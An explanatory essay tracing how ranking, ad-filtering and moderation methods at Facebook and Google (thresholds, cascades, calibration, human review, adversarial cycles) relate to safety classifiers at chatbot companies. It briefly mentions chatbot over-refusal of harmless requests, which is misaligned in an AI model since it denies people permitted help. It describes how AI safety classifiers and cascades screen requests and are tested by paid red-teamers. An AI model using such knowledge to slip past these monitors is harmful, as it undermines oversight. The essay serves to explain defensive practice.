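# How machine learning for ranking, advertising and content moderation at large platforms shaped AI safety practice

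## How platforms used machine learning before chatbots

Large online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search carry far more material than their staff could read. From about 2010, they relied on machine learning for much of the sorting. Machine learning software infers patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Platforms used it to order posts and videos for each user, choose advertisements, and search for spam, fraud and abuse. Searching for abuse is part of content moderation, which means finding and acting on content or accounts that break a platform's rules. Companies also call content moderation "integrity" or "trust and safety".

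Companies that build chatbots now face similar problems. They use models that make mistakes to screen enormous numbers of conversations, very few of which are dangerous. By the time these companies started, engineers at the platforms had spent about a decade learning to measure rare harms, tune their models and organise human review. Judging how much of AI safety practice descends from that work requires some knowledge of both kinds of system.

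### One post on Facebook

Facebook described how its feed works in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), using the example of an invented user, Juan, who logs in a day after his last visit. His friends, groups and pages have shared more than a thousand posts that could appear in his feed, including a photo of a cocker spaniel, a video of a friend's morning run and four sourdough recipes. A recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and ranks the items by those predictions, has about a second to sort them.

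The system works in passes. It gathers the candidates, including posts it ranked for Juan last time that he didn't scroll far enough to see, and runs integrity checks on all of them. A small model that needs little computing power then cuts the list to about 500, which leaves enough for larger neural networks to score the remaining posts. These networks make several predictions about each post, such as the chance that Juan will like it or comment on it. Juan may be more likely to "like" the running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way, so the system combines the predictions into one score and puts the posts in order. A final pass breaks up runs of similar items. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which the company updated in June 2026, still describes a lightweight model that picks roughly 500 posts.

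Deciding what the score should measure is harder. Facebook's stated aim was long-term value to the user, which nobody can observe directly, so its models predict likes and comments, which are easy to count. Such a count is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. Meta concedes in its guide to feed ranking that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value, and says this is why it combines more than 100 prediction models. It also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to make further predictions. A survey answer is still a proxy, though probably a closer one than a click.

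A platform can check whether a change to the scoring helps by running an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. Suppose engineers want to give predicted comments more weight. They show the new ordering to a random 1% of users, keep a similar group on the old ordering, and compare the two groups some weeks later. Because chance decided who got which version, a difference too big to be luck must come from the change. But the engineers may have measured the wrong thing. If comments go up because the posts at the top now make people angry, the test still counts as a success.

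Advertisements are added last, after the ordinary posts have been ranked. Meta fills these places by auction. Instagram, which Meta owns, tells its users that every eligible ad gets a total value score, which depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, and an estimate of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as install an app. The highest bid therefore may not win. A wrong estimate can give the place to the wrong ad, so a company has a commercial reason to want calibrated predictions, meaning that events forecast at 2% happen about 2% of the time.

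The post also has to pass classifiers, which are models that score how well an item fits a category such as spam or hate speech. According to Meta (2022), one model makes the prediction and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it lower down, so fewer people see it) or send it to a human reviewer. The enforcement system usually acts when the score is above a set threshold.

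One classifier can have several thresholds. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) describes a workflow, based on experience at Facebook, in which software may remove a post immediately if the classifier's confidence is very high. Reviewers check doubtful cases and posts that users have reported, and the network may demote a flagged post while it awaits review. A post that becomes popular can be checked again, partly because its audience has by then supplied new evidence. For instance, a post is more likely to be a hoax if it receives fifteen disbelieving or fact-checking comments in its first thousand views.

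Reviewers decide live cases, such as whether a post comes down, while raters label examples for training or measurement. Meta says its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them trivial or plainly innocent. It now ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Some posts need only a glance, but others can only be judged in context. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that bullying depends on the relationship between the people involved, and that a word used as a slur by one speaker may be used with pride by another. Reviewers can pass the hardest cases to specialists. Reviewers' decisions also become training examples for the classifier.

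The division of work between people and software is still changing. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, dated March 2026, describes a phased shift towards "AI-first enforcement", in which people write the policies, test the models and continue to make the highest-stakes decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Engineers measure a classifier's two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. Meta illustrates the difficulty with three images: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. Software that matches images loosely will also remove the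 true version, while stricter matching will miss the screenshot.

Halevy and colleagues argue that integrity systems must favour recall, because harmful posts that stay up can do severe damage, and that reviewers should then make the final decisions. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) likewise treats moderation as a task of finding a very high proportion of the bad material. This policy is reasonable but becomes expensive when violations are rare.

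Suppose that 100 posts in a batch of 1,000,000 break a rule. A classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of innocent posts would flag 90 of the posts that break the rule and about 10,000 that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. The classifier flags about 111 posts that break no rules for each violation it catches. Accuracy is close to useless as a measure of success here, because this classifier scores 99% and one that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

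In general, if a share *p* of posts break the rule, recall is *r*, and the classifier flags a share *f* of innocent posts, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, most flagged posts are innocent unless *f* is tiny too. To reach 90% precision in this example without losing recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 posts, or one in every 100,000 innocent posts. That rate is a thousand times lower than 1%, and better training alone will rarely achieve it.

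If the platform deleted everything flagged, it would take down 9,999 innocent posts. A much higher threshold would spare most of those but also let more violations through. Platforms usually check posts in tiers instead. The first classifier is fast and has already cleared 99% of the posts, so a slower model, or one that sees more context, can examine the remaining 10,089. If it clears 99% of the false flags and keeps all 90 real violations, about 190 posts remain, nearly half of them violations, which is few enough for people to read. (The feed saves computation in the same way when a small model cuts a thousand candidates to 500.) This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Two models trained on the same labels may well make the same errors, such as misreading a joke, which is one reason to have a person do the final check.

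None of this helps with the 10 violations that the classifier missed. They are among 989,911 unflagged posts, and the platform cannot calculate its recall without estimating how many there are. It cannot label every post, so it has to draw a sample. A simple random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would contain only 0.1 missed violations on average, so the platform has to sample more heavily from posts that are likelier to be violations, then correct for the imbalance. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that recall can be calculated from a good estimate of prevalence, the share of all views, messages or users in which a given harm occurs. The platform multiplies the number of posts by the share that break the rules and compares the result with the number of takedowns. Even this fails for some of the gravest and rarest harms. Halevy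 and colleagues report that child-safety violations were too infrequent to measure by prevalence.

### One request to a chatbot

A chatbot writes its own content instead of hosting other people's, so the first safeguard is applied during training, before anyone uses it. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different skill from following instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback became the standard way to teach it to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used this method to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

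OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which predicts human judgements. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. The contractors preferred answers from a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preference for InstructGPT, so the preference was not limited to the people whose judgements had trained it.

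The reward score is a proxy metric, as is the predicted "like" in Juan's feed. Facebook's models learned from what its users did, while InstructGPT's learned from what a few dozen paid people said they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, not to "human values" at large.

Developers also use what they learn after release in further training. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when monitoring finds harmful answers from the company's chatbot Claude, safety staff can work with the training teams to update the reward models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on difficult conversations taken from real use of released systems, with the surrounding safeguards switched off to measure only the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also measures over-refusal, a chatbot's refusal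 of harmless requests. This is similar to a platform wrongly removing a harmless post, and in both cases reducing the error risks letting more harmful content through.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request to its Claude Fable models. They cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If someone asks for help building malware, the system normally passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. It provides no substitute answer when someone tries to extract the model's reasoning. Falling back to a weaker model is a compromise between answering and refusing, much like demoting a post instead of leaving it alone or deleting it.

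If the input check finds nothing, the model starts to answer, and the system checks the answer too. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) look for harmful output as well as forbidden requests, and can block a reply partway through. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts, completions and uploaded files. Timing varies between companies, but Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative-AI safety team, reports that most teams display the answer while the output check is still running, assuming most answers are fine.

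After accounts and conversations are flagged, trained staff at OpenAI assess them in context. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes thresholds that staff continually refine, queues of edge cases for human review, and regular audits of the classifiers, all of which would be familiar to a Facebook reviewer. OpenAI titled its public account *Transparency & content moderation*, using the platforms' term.

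Because harmful conversations are rare, false alarms are a problem for chatbot classifiers too. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On hundreds of synthetic prompts, it detected 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms. But if 300 of those prompts were harmless, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be nearly 1%, and a 1% rate was enough to make precision very low in the example of the million posts. In real traffic, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about Middle East events then in the news. A second stage, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of current events.

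### Where a resemblance comes from

A platform and an AI company may both use thresholds, tiers and review queues without one having learned from the other. Links between the two can be of three different kinds.

The easiest link to establish is documented borrowing, where a paper cites the earlier method or a company openly uses the earlier tool. *TAR on Social Media* is an example, although here the method comes into the platforms' field from legal work. The paper proposes using technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from people's decisions which documents they should read next, for social media posts.

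Influence through people changing jobs is harder to trace. Forum AI's essay compares safety work on Meta's generative AI to repeating fifteen years of moderation decisions at high speed. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, observe that many trust and safety roles, such as policy design and threat analysis, resemble jobs in responsible AI, which presumably makes it easy to change fields. A career history shows that someone could have brought a method with them, but separate evidence is needed to show that they did.

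The remaining possibility is that two groups reached the same answer independently. Anyone who has to find 100 bad items in a million will be drawn towards tiered screening and human review, even if nobody on the team has worked at Facebook. Reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to have developed independently of recommender systems. Both learn from human responses, but Ouyang and colleagues trace their technique to experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, and then to work on summarising text. Anthropic's passing comparison of its nuclear classifier to an email spam filter helps newcomers picture the classifier but is not evidence of where its engineers got the idea.

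## Google's filter for harmful advertisements

In August 2011, six Google employees published *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey et al., 2011), an unusually complete description of a safety classifier in daily use. The paper explains how Google found and blocked ads that sold counterfeit goods, made false medical claims, or led to malware or phishing pages, which imitate another site to collect personal information. It includes many of the techniques that Facebook and the AI companies later described.

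Google had millions of advertisers, nearly all of them honest, and billions of landing pages, the web pages that ads lead to. It did not think it could reject more good ads in order to catch more bad ones, or the reverse, though Halevy and colleagues would later argue that integrity systems should favour recall. David Baker, the engineering director responsible, explained Google's position in Search Engine Land's *Behind The Scenes In Google’s Battle Against Bad Ads*. Rejecting good ads damaged relationships with honest advertisers, while letting bad ads through led critics to accuse Google of profiting from them. The company had recently paid the US Justice Department $500 million over illegal and malicious ads.

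### Automatic verdicts and doubtful cases

A single threshold cannot keep both false positives and false negatives low, so Google used its models in two ways. When the models were very confident, software blocked or approved the ad automatically. Lower thresholds catch more harmful ads but also flag many harmless ones, so at lower scores the models only helped choose which ads experts should review.

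Google's *inside view on ads review* (2012) describes the process from the advertiser's side. A quick check ran as soon as an ad came in. If it found nothing, the ad could appear, but only on google.com and only to users who had turned off SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit results. If it flagged the ad, Google usually didn't show the ad at all while it ran further checks using heavier models, a set of rules and an analysis of the landing page. A person decided any cases that were still unresolved. Google reviewed whole sites and advertisers' accounts in the same way, since a banned advertiser could open another account. When the software's result for an account was uncertain, Google stopped all of that account's ads until a person had decided.

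Reviewers could instead spend their time on the items with the highest scores, and many moderation teams do. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two policies on online comments. They trained models on Wikipedia discussions, ran them on a million comments from news sites, and simulated a moderator who could check only a fixed share. One policy sent the moderator the comments with the highest predicted probability *p* of being toxic. The other sent the most uncertain ones, measured by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.5. Sending the uncertain comments worked consistently better. The benefit of review follows a simple formula:

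accuracy with review = accuracy of the model alone + *αe*,

where *α* is the share of comments reviewed and *e* is the share of those that the model had got wrong. If moderators check 10% of comments and the model was wrong about 30% of these, accuracy rises by 3 percentage points. The formula assumes that moderators never make mistakes, an assumption Google did not make about its own staff.

### Training models on rare violations

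Google's most effective models were linear. They multiplied each feature of an ad by a learned weight and added up the results. The features included the words in the ad and on its landing page, the page's layout and links, and the history of the advertiser's account. Words were matched inexactly, which made it harder for advertisers to escape detection by misspelling them.

Google needed to know which rule an ad broke, so it trained a separate model for each kind of violation. It trained each model only on ads with that violation and honest ads, leaving out other kinds of bad ads. This meant that more than one model could flag the same ad, such as an ad for counterfeit pills, which might be both fraudulent and dangerous.

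Ordinary training worked poorly because violations were so rare. A standard linear support vector machine, a common type of linear model, adds up a penalty for every example that it scores badly. In a batch like the earlier million posts with 100 violations, 999,900 of the penalty terms concern innocent items, so the model can do well while neglecting the violations. Google trained on pairs instead, each consisting of one violating ad and one honest ad, with the penalty

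max(0, 1 − (*s*(violating) − *s*(honest))),

where *s* is the model's score. The penalty disappears once the violating ad outscores the honest one by at least 1. Since every pair contains a violation, the model cannot neglect them. The million posts would make about 100 million pairs, but the training algorithm samples pairs at random and does not have to go through them all. This change improved recall by as much as 15% at the precision Google required for automatic blocking.

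For violations that were still too hard for a single model, Google used a cascade, a series of models in which each one removes some ads from consideration and passes on the rest. A coarse model with high recall cleared the obviously honest ads, and finer models with high precision, one for each kind of violation, examined the remainder. Cascades can have dozens of stages, but each stage needs tuning by hand, and after some experiments the team settled on two. As in Facebook's feed, using a small model first saves computation. It also removes the easy examples from the finer models' training data, leaving a much smaller set to learn from.

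For three difficult kinds of violation, the cascade caught more bad ads than a single model when precision had to be high. At lower precision the single model sometimes caught more, and Google could use it there to choose cases for the experts. Google rescaled the published graphs to hide the real figures, so outsiders cannot tell what precision or recall the filter achieved.

### Calibration, release tests and drift

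Google had dozens or hundreds of models and retrained them often, which made thresholds hard to maintain. The penalty on pairs depends only on differences between scores, so a raw score of 3 may indicate a different level of risk after retraining. Google therefore calibrated each model by fitting a function that turned raw scores into probabilities, using labelled ads it had kept out of training. Suppose a raw score of 3.0 in the old model and 2.4 in the new one both correspond to a 95% chance of a violation. If Google kept its threshold at 3.0, it would let through ads it used to block, whereas a probability threshold of 0.95 would work for both models.

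A model that gave every ad the same score, equal to the overall violation rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which ads break the rules. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a standard measure of how close predicted probabilities come to outcomes, was a poor guide to how well a model and its moderators performed together.

Google therefore released a retrained model only if it passed precision and recall tests on ads it had not been trained on. After release, engineers looked for drift, a change over time in the data or in the model's behaviour. They tracked each model's input features, its output scores, and the rate at which it blocked ads. If a model suddenly blocked twice as many ads as the day before, either advertisers had changed their behaviour or something at Google had broken. These checks are quick because they need no human labels, but without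 labels they cannot show whether the new decisions are wrong.

Google still uses much the same checks. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for ads that are offensive only when shown with a particular search, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. Engineers get an alert when the rolling average of the filter's scores moves too far. From time to time, a larger model also rescores samples of live traffic to check the smaller model that normally does the filtering.

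### One sample for five purposes

Expert judgement was the scarcest resource in the 2011 system, and Sculley and colleagues list five uses for it. Different ads suit each one.

| Use of expert labels | Ads that suit it |
|---|---|
| Deciding cases too hard for the software | High-scoring ads that are still running |
| Training better models | Ads with middling scores, where the models are least sure |
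| Noticing new tactics | Newly submitted ads |
| Protecting as many users as possible | Ads that Google shows most often |
| Measuring precision and recall without bias | Some ads at every score |

A simple random sample would serve only the last of these five aims, and would waste most of the experts' time on honest ads. The engineers first tried to give each ad a single "utility" score, but could not work out how to combine the aims or how to measure some of them. Instead, they grouped the ads by language, then into new ads, recently blocked ads and all others, and finally into bands based on a combined score from all the models. They could then choose how many ads to draw from each band, favouring widely shown ones, and correct for the uneven sampling when they calculated precision and recall.

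This increased the experts' effective impact by 50% compared with drawing separate samples for different purposes. It also produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster at no extra cost. Sculley and colleagues do not explain how they measured impact, so the 50% is hard to compare with other results.

When experts noticed a new kind of bad ad, Google could often build a model for it from a few dozen labels by asking them about the examples the model was least sure of. Google has since written that its older ad classifiers often needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of violating examples, so these quick models were probably stopgaps for narrow problems. Later Google work also reserved expert time for doubtful examples. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) summarizes a method in which a language model labels a large pool of examples and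 experts see only the confusing ones.

This approach fails if the model has no examples of the new violation to start from, so Google also gave experts a search tool that let them use their intuition to find bad ads. Some experts wrote rules by hand, and the engineers, who had a machine learning background, were surprised by how precise these rules were. Rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact, but they let Google respond to a new kind of attack within minutes of discovering it. Rules do not adapt when advertisers change tactics, so Google monitored each one and removed those that had stopped working. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses language models to enforce new violation patterns within days. This is slower than writing a rule, but a language model may also recognise variants that the rule would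 miss.

### Checking the raters

Google tested cheap crowd workers, recruited online for small labelling jobs, and found that their labels were not good enough for production use. The policies were intricate, and an ad designed to fool users could also fool an untrained labeller. Sculley and colleagues also thought it was risky to rely on anonymous volunteers to block abuse, because dishonest advertisers could take part and corrupt the results.

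The company therefore relied on specially trained experts who served as both raters and reviewers. According to Search Engine Land, Google tested new staff on ads that were not running, then moved them to ads with little traffic, and only later let them judge ads that many people would see.

Trained raters also make mistakes, and a wrong label harms both the model's training and its evaluation. Senior experts therefore re-rated a sample of each junior rater's work, which let Google measure the rater's precision and recall as it would a classifier's. A separate group of senior experts then checked these results. Separately, Google used something close to crowdsourcing to find out whether ordinary users judged ads the way its experts did. The two groups agreed strongly overall, which supports the experts' general standard but does not show that untrained people could have decided individual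 hard cases.

Violations are rare, which makes them harder for both people and software to identify. Kumar and colleagues report that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they see is inoffensive. The team tests raters on a "golden set" of clear-cut examples and keeps labels only from those who do well. For live experiments, the team now mainly uses a large model as the rater. When this model and human specialists disagreed about borderline ads, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often.

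In an A/B test evaluated by the rating model, the new filter cut offensive pairings by more than 80% without raising the rate of false alarms. This result depends on the rating model's accuracy. Both that model and the one that trained the filter are versions of Gemini, Google's family of language models, so they might make the same mistakes. The team gave them different architectures to reduce that risk.

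### Measuring what users saw

Google (2012) reported that in 2011 it closed about 150,000 accounts for trying to advertise counterfeit goods, and that its own detection and risk models found more than 95% of them. The number of closures can rise because a filter has improved or because more people are attacking it. Baker (2012) acknowledged in *The fight against scam ads* that advertisers whom Google caught opened new accounts even faster.

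Baker also described a measure that does not have this weakness. Human raters judged a large sample of the sites that Google advertised. Sites displayed more often were more likely to be sampled, so a fraudulent site counted for more if more people saw it. This measure is an early form of prevalence. By this measure, the proportion of bad ads fell by more than half between 2010 and 2011. Google did not publish the proportion, so the drop could have been from 2% to under 1% or from 0.02% to under 0.01%.

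Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* reports that in 2025 the company blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads, caught more than 99% of violating ads before they ran, and reduced wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%. It gives no prevalence figure and does not explain how Google counted the ads it missed. With billions of violating ads, a miss rate of even 1% would let tens of millions through.

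### The same steps in generative AI

Cascades have become more useful as the best classifiers have come to require more computation. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) selected about 400,000 of 400 million image ads for a language model to review, using signals that require little computation, such as similarity to known violations. They then applied the model's labels to near-duplicates, which doubled the number of ads labelled as violations.

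Anthropic uses a cascade to protect Claude against requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose first stage is a linear model, like Google's coarse filter in 2011. This model uses numbers that Claude already computes while writing a reply, so it needs almost no extra computation. In a month-long trial, it passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. As at Google, a false alarm in the first stage does little harm because it only triggers a closer check.

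Cunningham and colleagues found that the linear model's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, although all had trained on similar data. The two stages are therefore less likely to make the same mistakes, and together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

Anthropic's cascade lacks Google's last tier, review by human experts. An ad can wait for that review, but a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, so software has to decide doubtful cases and staff can examine a conversation only afterwards.

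Before releasing a chatbot, developers test it for both harmful answers and over-refusal, much as Google tested a retrained model for both recall and precision. Anthropic's trial was a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores real traffic without affecting users. This measures how often the system would refuse ordinary requests, but attacks are too rare in such traffic to show how many it would miss, so Anthropic paid people to try to break the system.

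Calibration is also a goal at OpenAI, which offers other companies a free model for detecting harmful content. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) promises scores that better reflect the probability of a violation and stay more consistent between versions, the same aim Google had in 2011. However, OpenAI's current guide warns developers that rules based on these scores may need recalibration as the model changes. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training process also includes expert labels and a search for informative examples.

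None of this shows that AI companies borrowed from the ad filter. Cunningham and colleagues compare their cascade to OpenAI's two-tier filters and to research on saving computation, and do not mention advertising. Sculley and colleagues took cascades from face recognition and email spam filtering, where AI companies could also have found them. *Blending machines and humans to get very high accuracy* (2011), a blog post from the month after Sculley and colleagues' paper appeared, called the techniques "applicable well beyond detecting naughty advertisers", but its example was advertising on mobile phones.

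There is slightly more evidence of influence through staff. Ian Kivlichan is the first author listed on OpenAI's 2024 announcement, and the same name comes first on the 2021 study of moderators, which was written at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. If this is the same person, he would connect OpenAI to Google's work on calibration and human review, though not to the ad filter in particular. Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google and OpenAI SRE Todd Underwood joins Anthropic* reports that Underwood, who founded Google's group for keeping machine learning systems reliable, later worked at OpenAI and then became head of reliability at Anthropic. He could have brought Google's monitoring practices with him, but the article does not connect him with the ad filter or with safety classifiers.

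## Facebook's defences against spam and fake accounts

Google could hold back a doubtful ad while it ran more checks, but Facebook's users expect messages and friend requests to arrive at once. In 2011 the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla described in *Facebook Immune System* how the company looked for abuse under this constraint. The system checked every user action, including viewing something, which came to 25 billion checks a day and 650,000 a second at peak. When an action had to wait for the result, the check took less than 50 milliseconds.

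Much of the abuse came from stolen accounts, which Facebook returned to their owners, and fake accounts, which it deleted. Some came from real people who, for instance, sent friend requests to strangers. Facebook found that explaining the site to these users helped a lot.

Analysts combined several signals in short rules. In one published example, the system moved a message to the recipient's spam folder if it contained a link, a fake-account classifier gave a score above 0.41, and a bad-link classifier gave one above 0.74. A rule like this can use a lower threshold for each score than either would need alone.

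### The adversarial cycle

Spammers lose money when a classifier learns to recognise them, so they change what they do. People who use a search engine have no reason to mislead it, because they benefit when it learns what they want. Stein and colleagues divide the contest between spammers and classifiers into four phases, which can repeat indefinitely.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it | What Facebook tries to do |
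|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack runs unnoticed | Attacker | Shorten it with user reports and software that looks for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed the attack and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten it by releasing new models quickly |
| Defend | The response works, and the attacker has not realised | Facebook | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker looks for a way round the response | Facebook | Lengthen it by using signals that are costly to change |

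Facebook aimed to make attacks unprofitable, since an attacker who spends longer on each workaround and gets less use out of it may give up. One way to hide a response from attackers was to let a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages after hiding them from everyone else.

The choice of signals matters most when attackers adapt to a defence. In an early phishing campaign, attackers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of friends. Facebook filtered the text, so the attackers added punctuation and images. Facebook then turned to spam reports and to IP addresses, which show where a device connects to the internet. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but to change their addresses the attackers had to route their traffic through proxies or networks of hijacked computers. Engineers normally choose the features that make a classifier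 most accurate, but when attackers adapt, a slightly less accurate feature could be better if it would take them longer to get round.

Every signal eventually becomes easier for attackers to get around. For example, they started running malware on hijacked computers, which gave them the victims' real IP addresses. Against malware, Facebook relied mostly on the victim's friends to mark messages as spam. Attackers could also file false reports, so the system tracked each reporter's reputation and limited how many reports counted.

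### When speed matters more than accuracy

Stein and colleagues compare two responses to a growing attack and prefer the faster one. It has a false-positive rate of 2% and is ready today, when the attack has reached 1,000 users. The other halves that rate but is not ready until tomorrow, when the attack will have reached 100,000 users. If the rate applies to the affected users, acting today causes 20 mistakes, compared with 1,000 tomorrow. Waiting also exposes another 99,000 people to the attack. Halving the error rate reduces the number of mistakes only if the attack less than doubles during the delay, and phishing can grow much faster because attackers can use each stolen account to capture others.

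Spending another day refining one model also keeps engineers from working on other attacks, and their training data goes out of date as the attacker changes tactics. Facebook therefore built the system so that staff could add models, rules and new signals while it was running. Previously, to add a new signal, engineers had to write, review and test code, then send it to thousands of machines.

A 2% error rate across all 25 billion daily checks, however, would mean 500 million mistakes a day, so Facebook could accept such a rate only for a small group of actions that already looked like part of an attack. The rate is also easier to accept when the response is mild, because a user can retrieve a message from a spam folder more easily than recover a disabled account.

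### Judging an account by its connections

By 2021, Facebook's existing systems caught most abusive accounts, but the ones they missed looked much like real users. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company found more of these by examining what each account was connected to. An attacker decides how many friend requests a fake account sends, but has little control over how many its friends send or how old their accounts are.

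"Deep" refers to how far the system followed connections through the network of friends, groups, devices and IP addresses. It typically went two steps out from an account, sampled up to 50 neighbours for each feature, and summarised them with averages, percentiles and similar statistics. This gave more than 20,000 features for each account.

The team deliberately left out features of the account itself. An experimental spam model had learned to rely on whether an account posted links. It flagged almost everyone who did, and spammers could have evaded it by putting the web address in a picture. Attackers often give fake accounts a young age, so leaving out age, gender and country also reduced the risk of penalising young users.

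A model with 20,000 inputs needs a great many examples, but reviewers had to consider hundreds of signals to judge a single account. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the system in two stages:

1. A neural network learned from more than 30 million rough labels, which came from user reports, simple rules and the signatures of known attacks. When reviewers checked a sample, 90% to 95% of the labels were right. The network learned to recognise fake, stolen, spamming and scamming accounts, and condensed the thousands of features into 32 numbers.
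2. A much smaller model took those 32 numbers and learned from 240,000 careful labels by human reviewers.

OpenAI also followed a large, rough stage of training with a small, careful one when it built InstructGPT. Both methods are forms of transfer learning, an older and more general technique, so the resemblance is not evidence that OpenAI borrowed from Facebook.

On accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, the two-stage system, trained on both rough and careful labels, found 50% of the abusive ones at 95% precision, compared with 22% for a version trained only on rough labels. A model using only the account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision. But half of the accounts in this test were abusive. Unless the team corrected for that, the same threshold would give a precision of only about 50% in a population where 5% of accounts were abusive. Reviewers who checked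 a sample of the accounts flagged on the live site found that at least 97% were abusive, so Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold there.

To measure the system's overall effect, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day for a month. On average, 3.8% of accounts were abusive. Adding back the accounts that only this system had caught gave an estimate of 5.2% without it, so the system had reduced abusive accounts by about 27%. This may overstate the benefit, because an attacker who replaced each deleted account with a new one could add several deletions to the count, but would have kept only one account if the system hadn't existed.

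Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's earlier systems within hours, but the team saw no sign of this during the month. Ordinary A/B tests are poor at predicting such adaptation, because attackers have little reason to respond to a defence that affects only a few accounts. A new defence may therefore look better in the trial than after release. Facebook sometimes held back enforcement on a random group of suspected accounts to see whether they became abusive. This measured precision more reliably but allowed some abuse to happen.

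The method is weakest on accounts with few connections. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 Facebook accounts, mostly created in Pakistan, that an operator had apparently stockpiled for later scams. They posted little or nothing, so classifiers that look for suspicious behaviour had almost no activity to analyse. Meta found them partly through their names, which software had assembled from Hindi characters in combinations that no native speaker would use.

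### Account bans at AI companies

AI companies, too, judge accounts as well as individual requests. OpenAI's investigators look at the language of a user's prompts, the user's active hours and registration details. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case in which someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address they used to open a ChatGPT account. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how they organised the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. It extended its automated detection to cover the behaviour it had identified.

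Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides this work into a sequence: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Disrupting means banning the accounts involved, and strengthening means using the findings to improve classifiers and policies. The sequence covers the defender's half of Facebook's cycle, though it does not cite Facebook. Anthropic's reports use terms from computer security, a field both companies could have drawn on.

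Anthropic's bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) to 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, July 2026).

These totals can rise without a matching rise in harmful use, as with Google's closures of advertisers' accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, and a user banned for this may have done nothing harmful.

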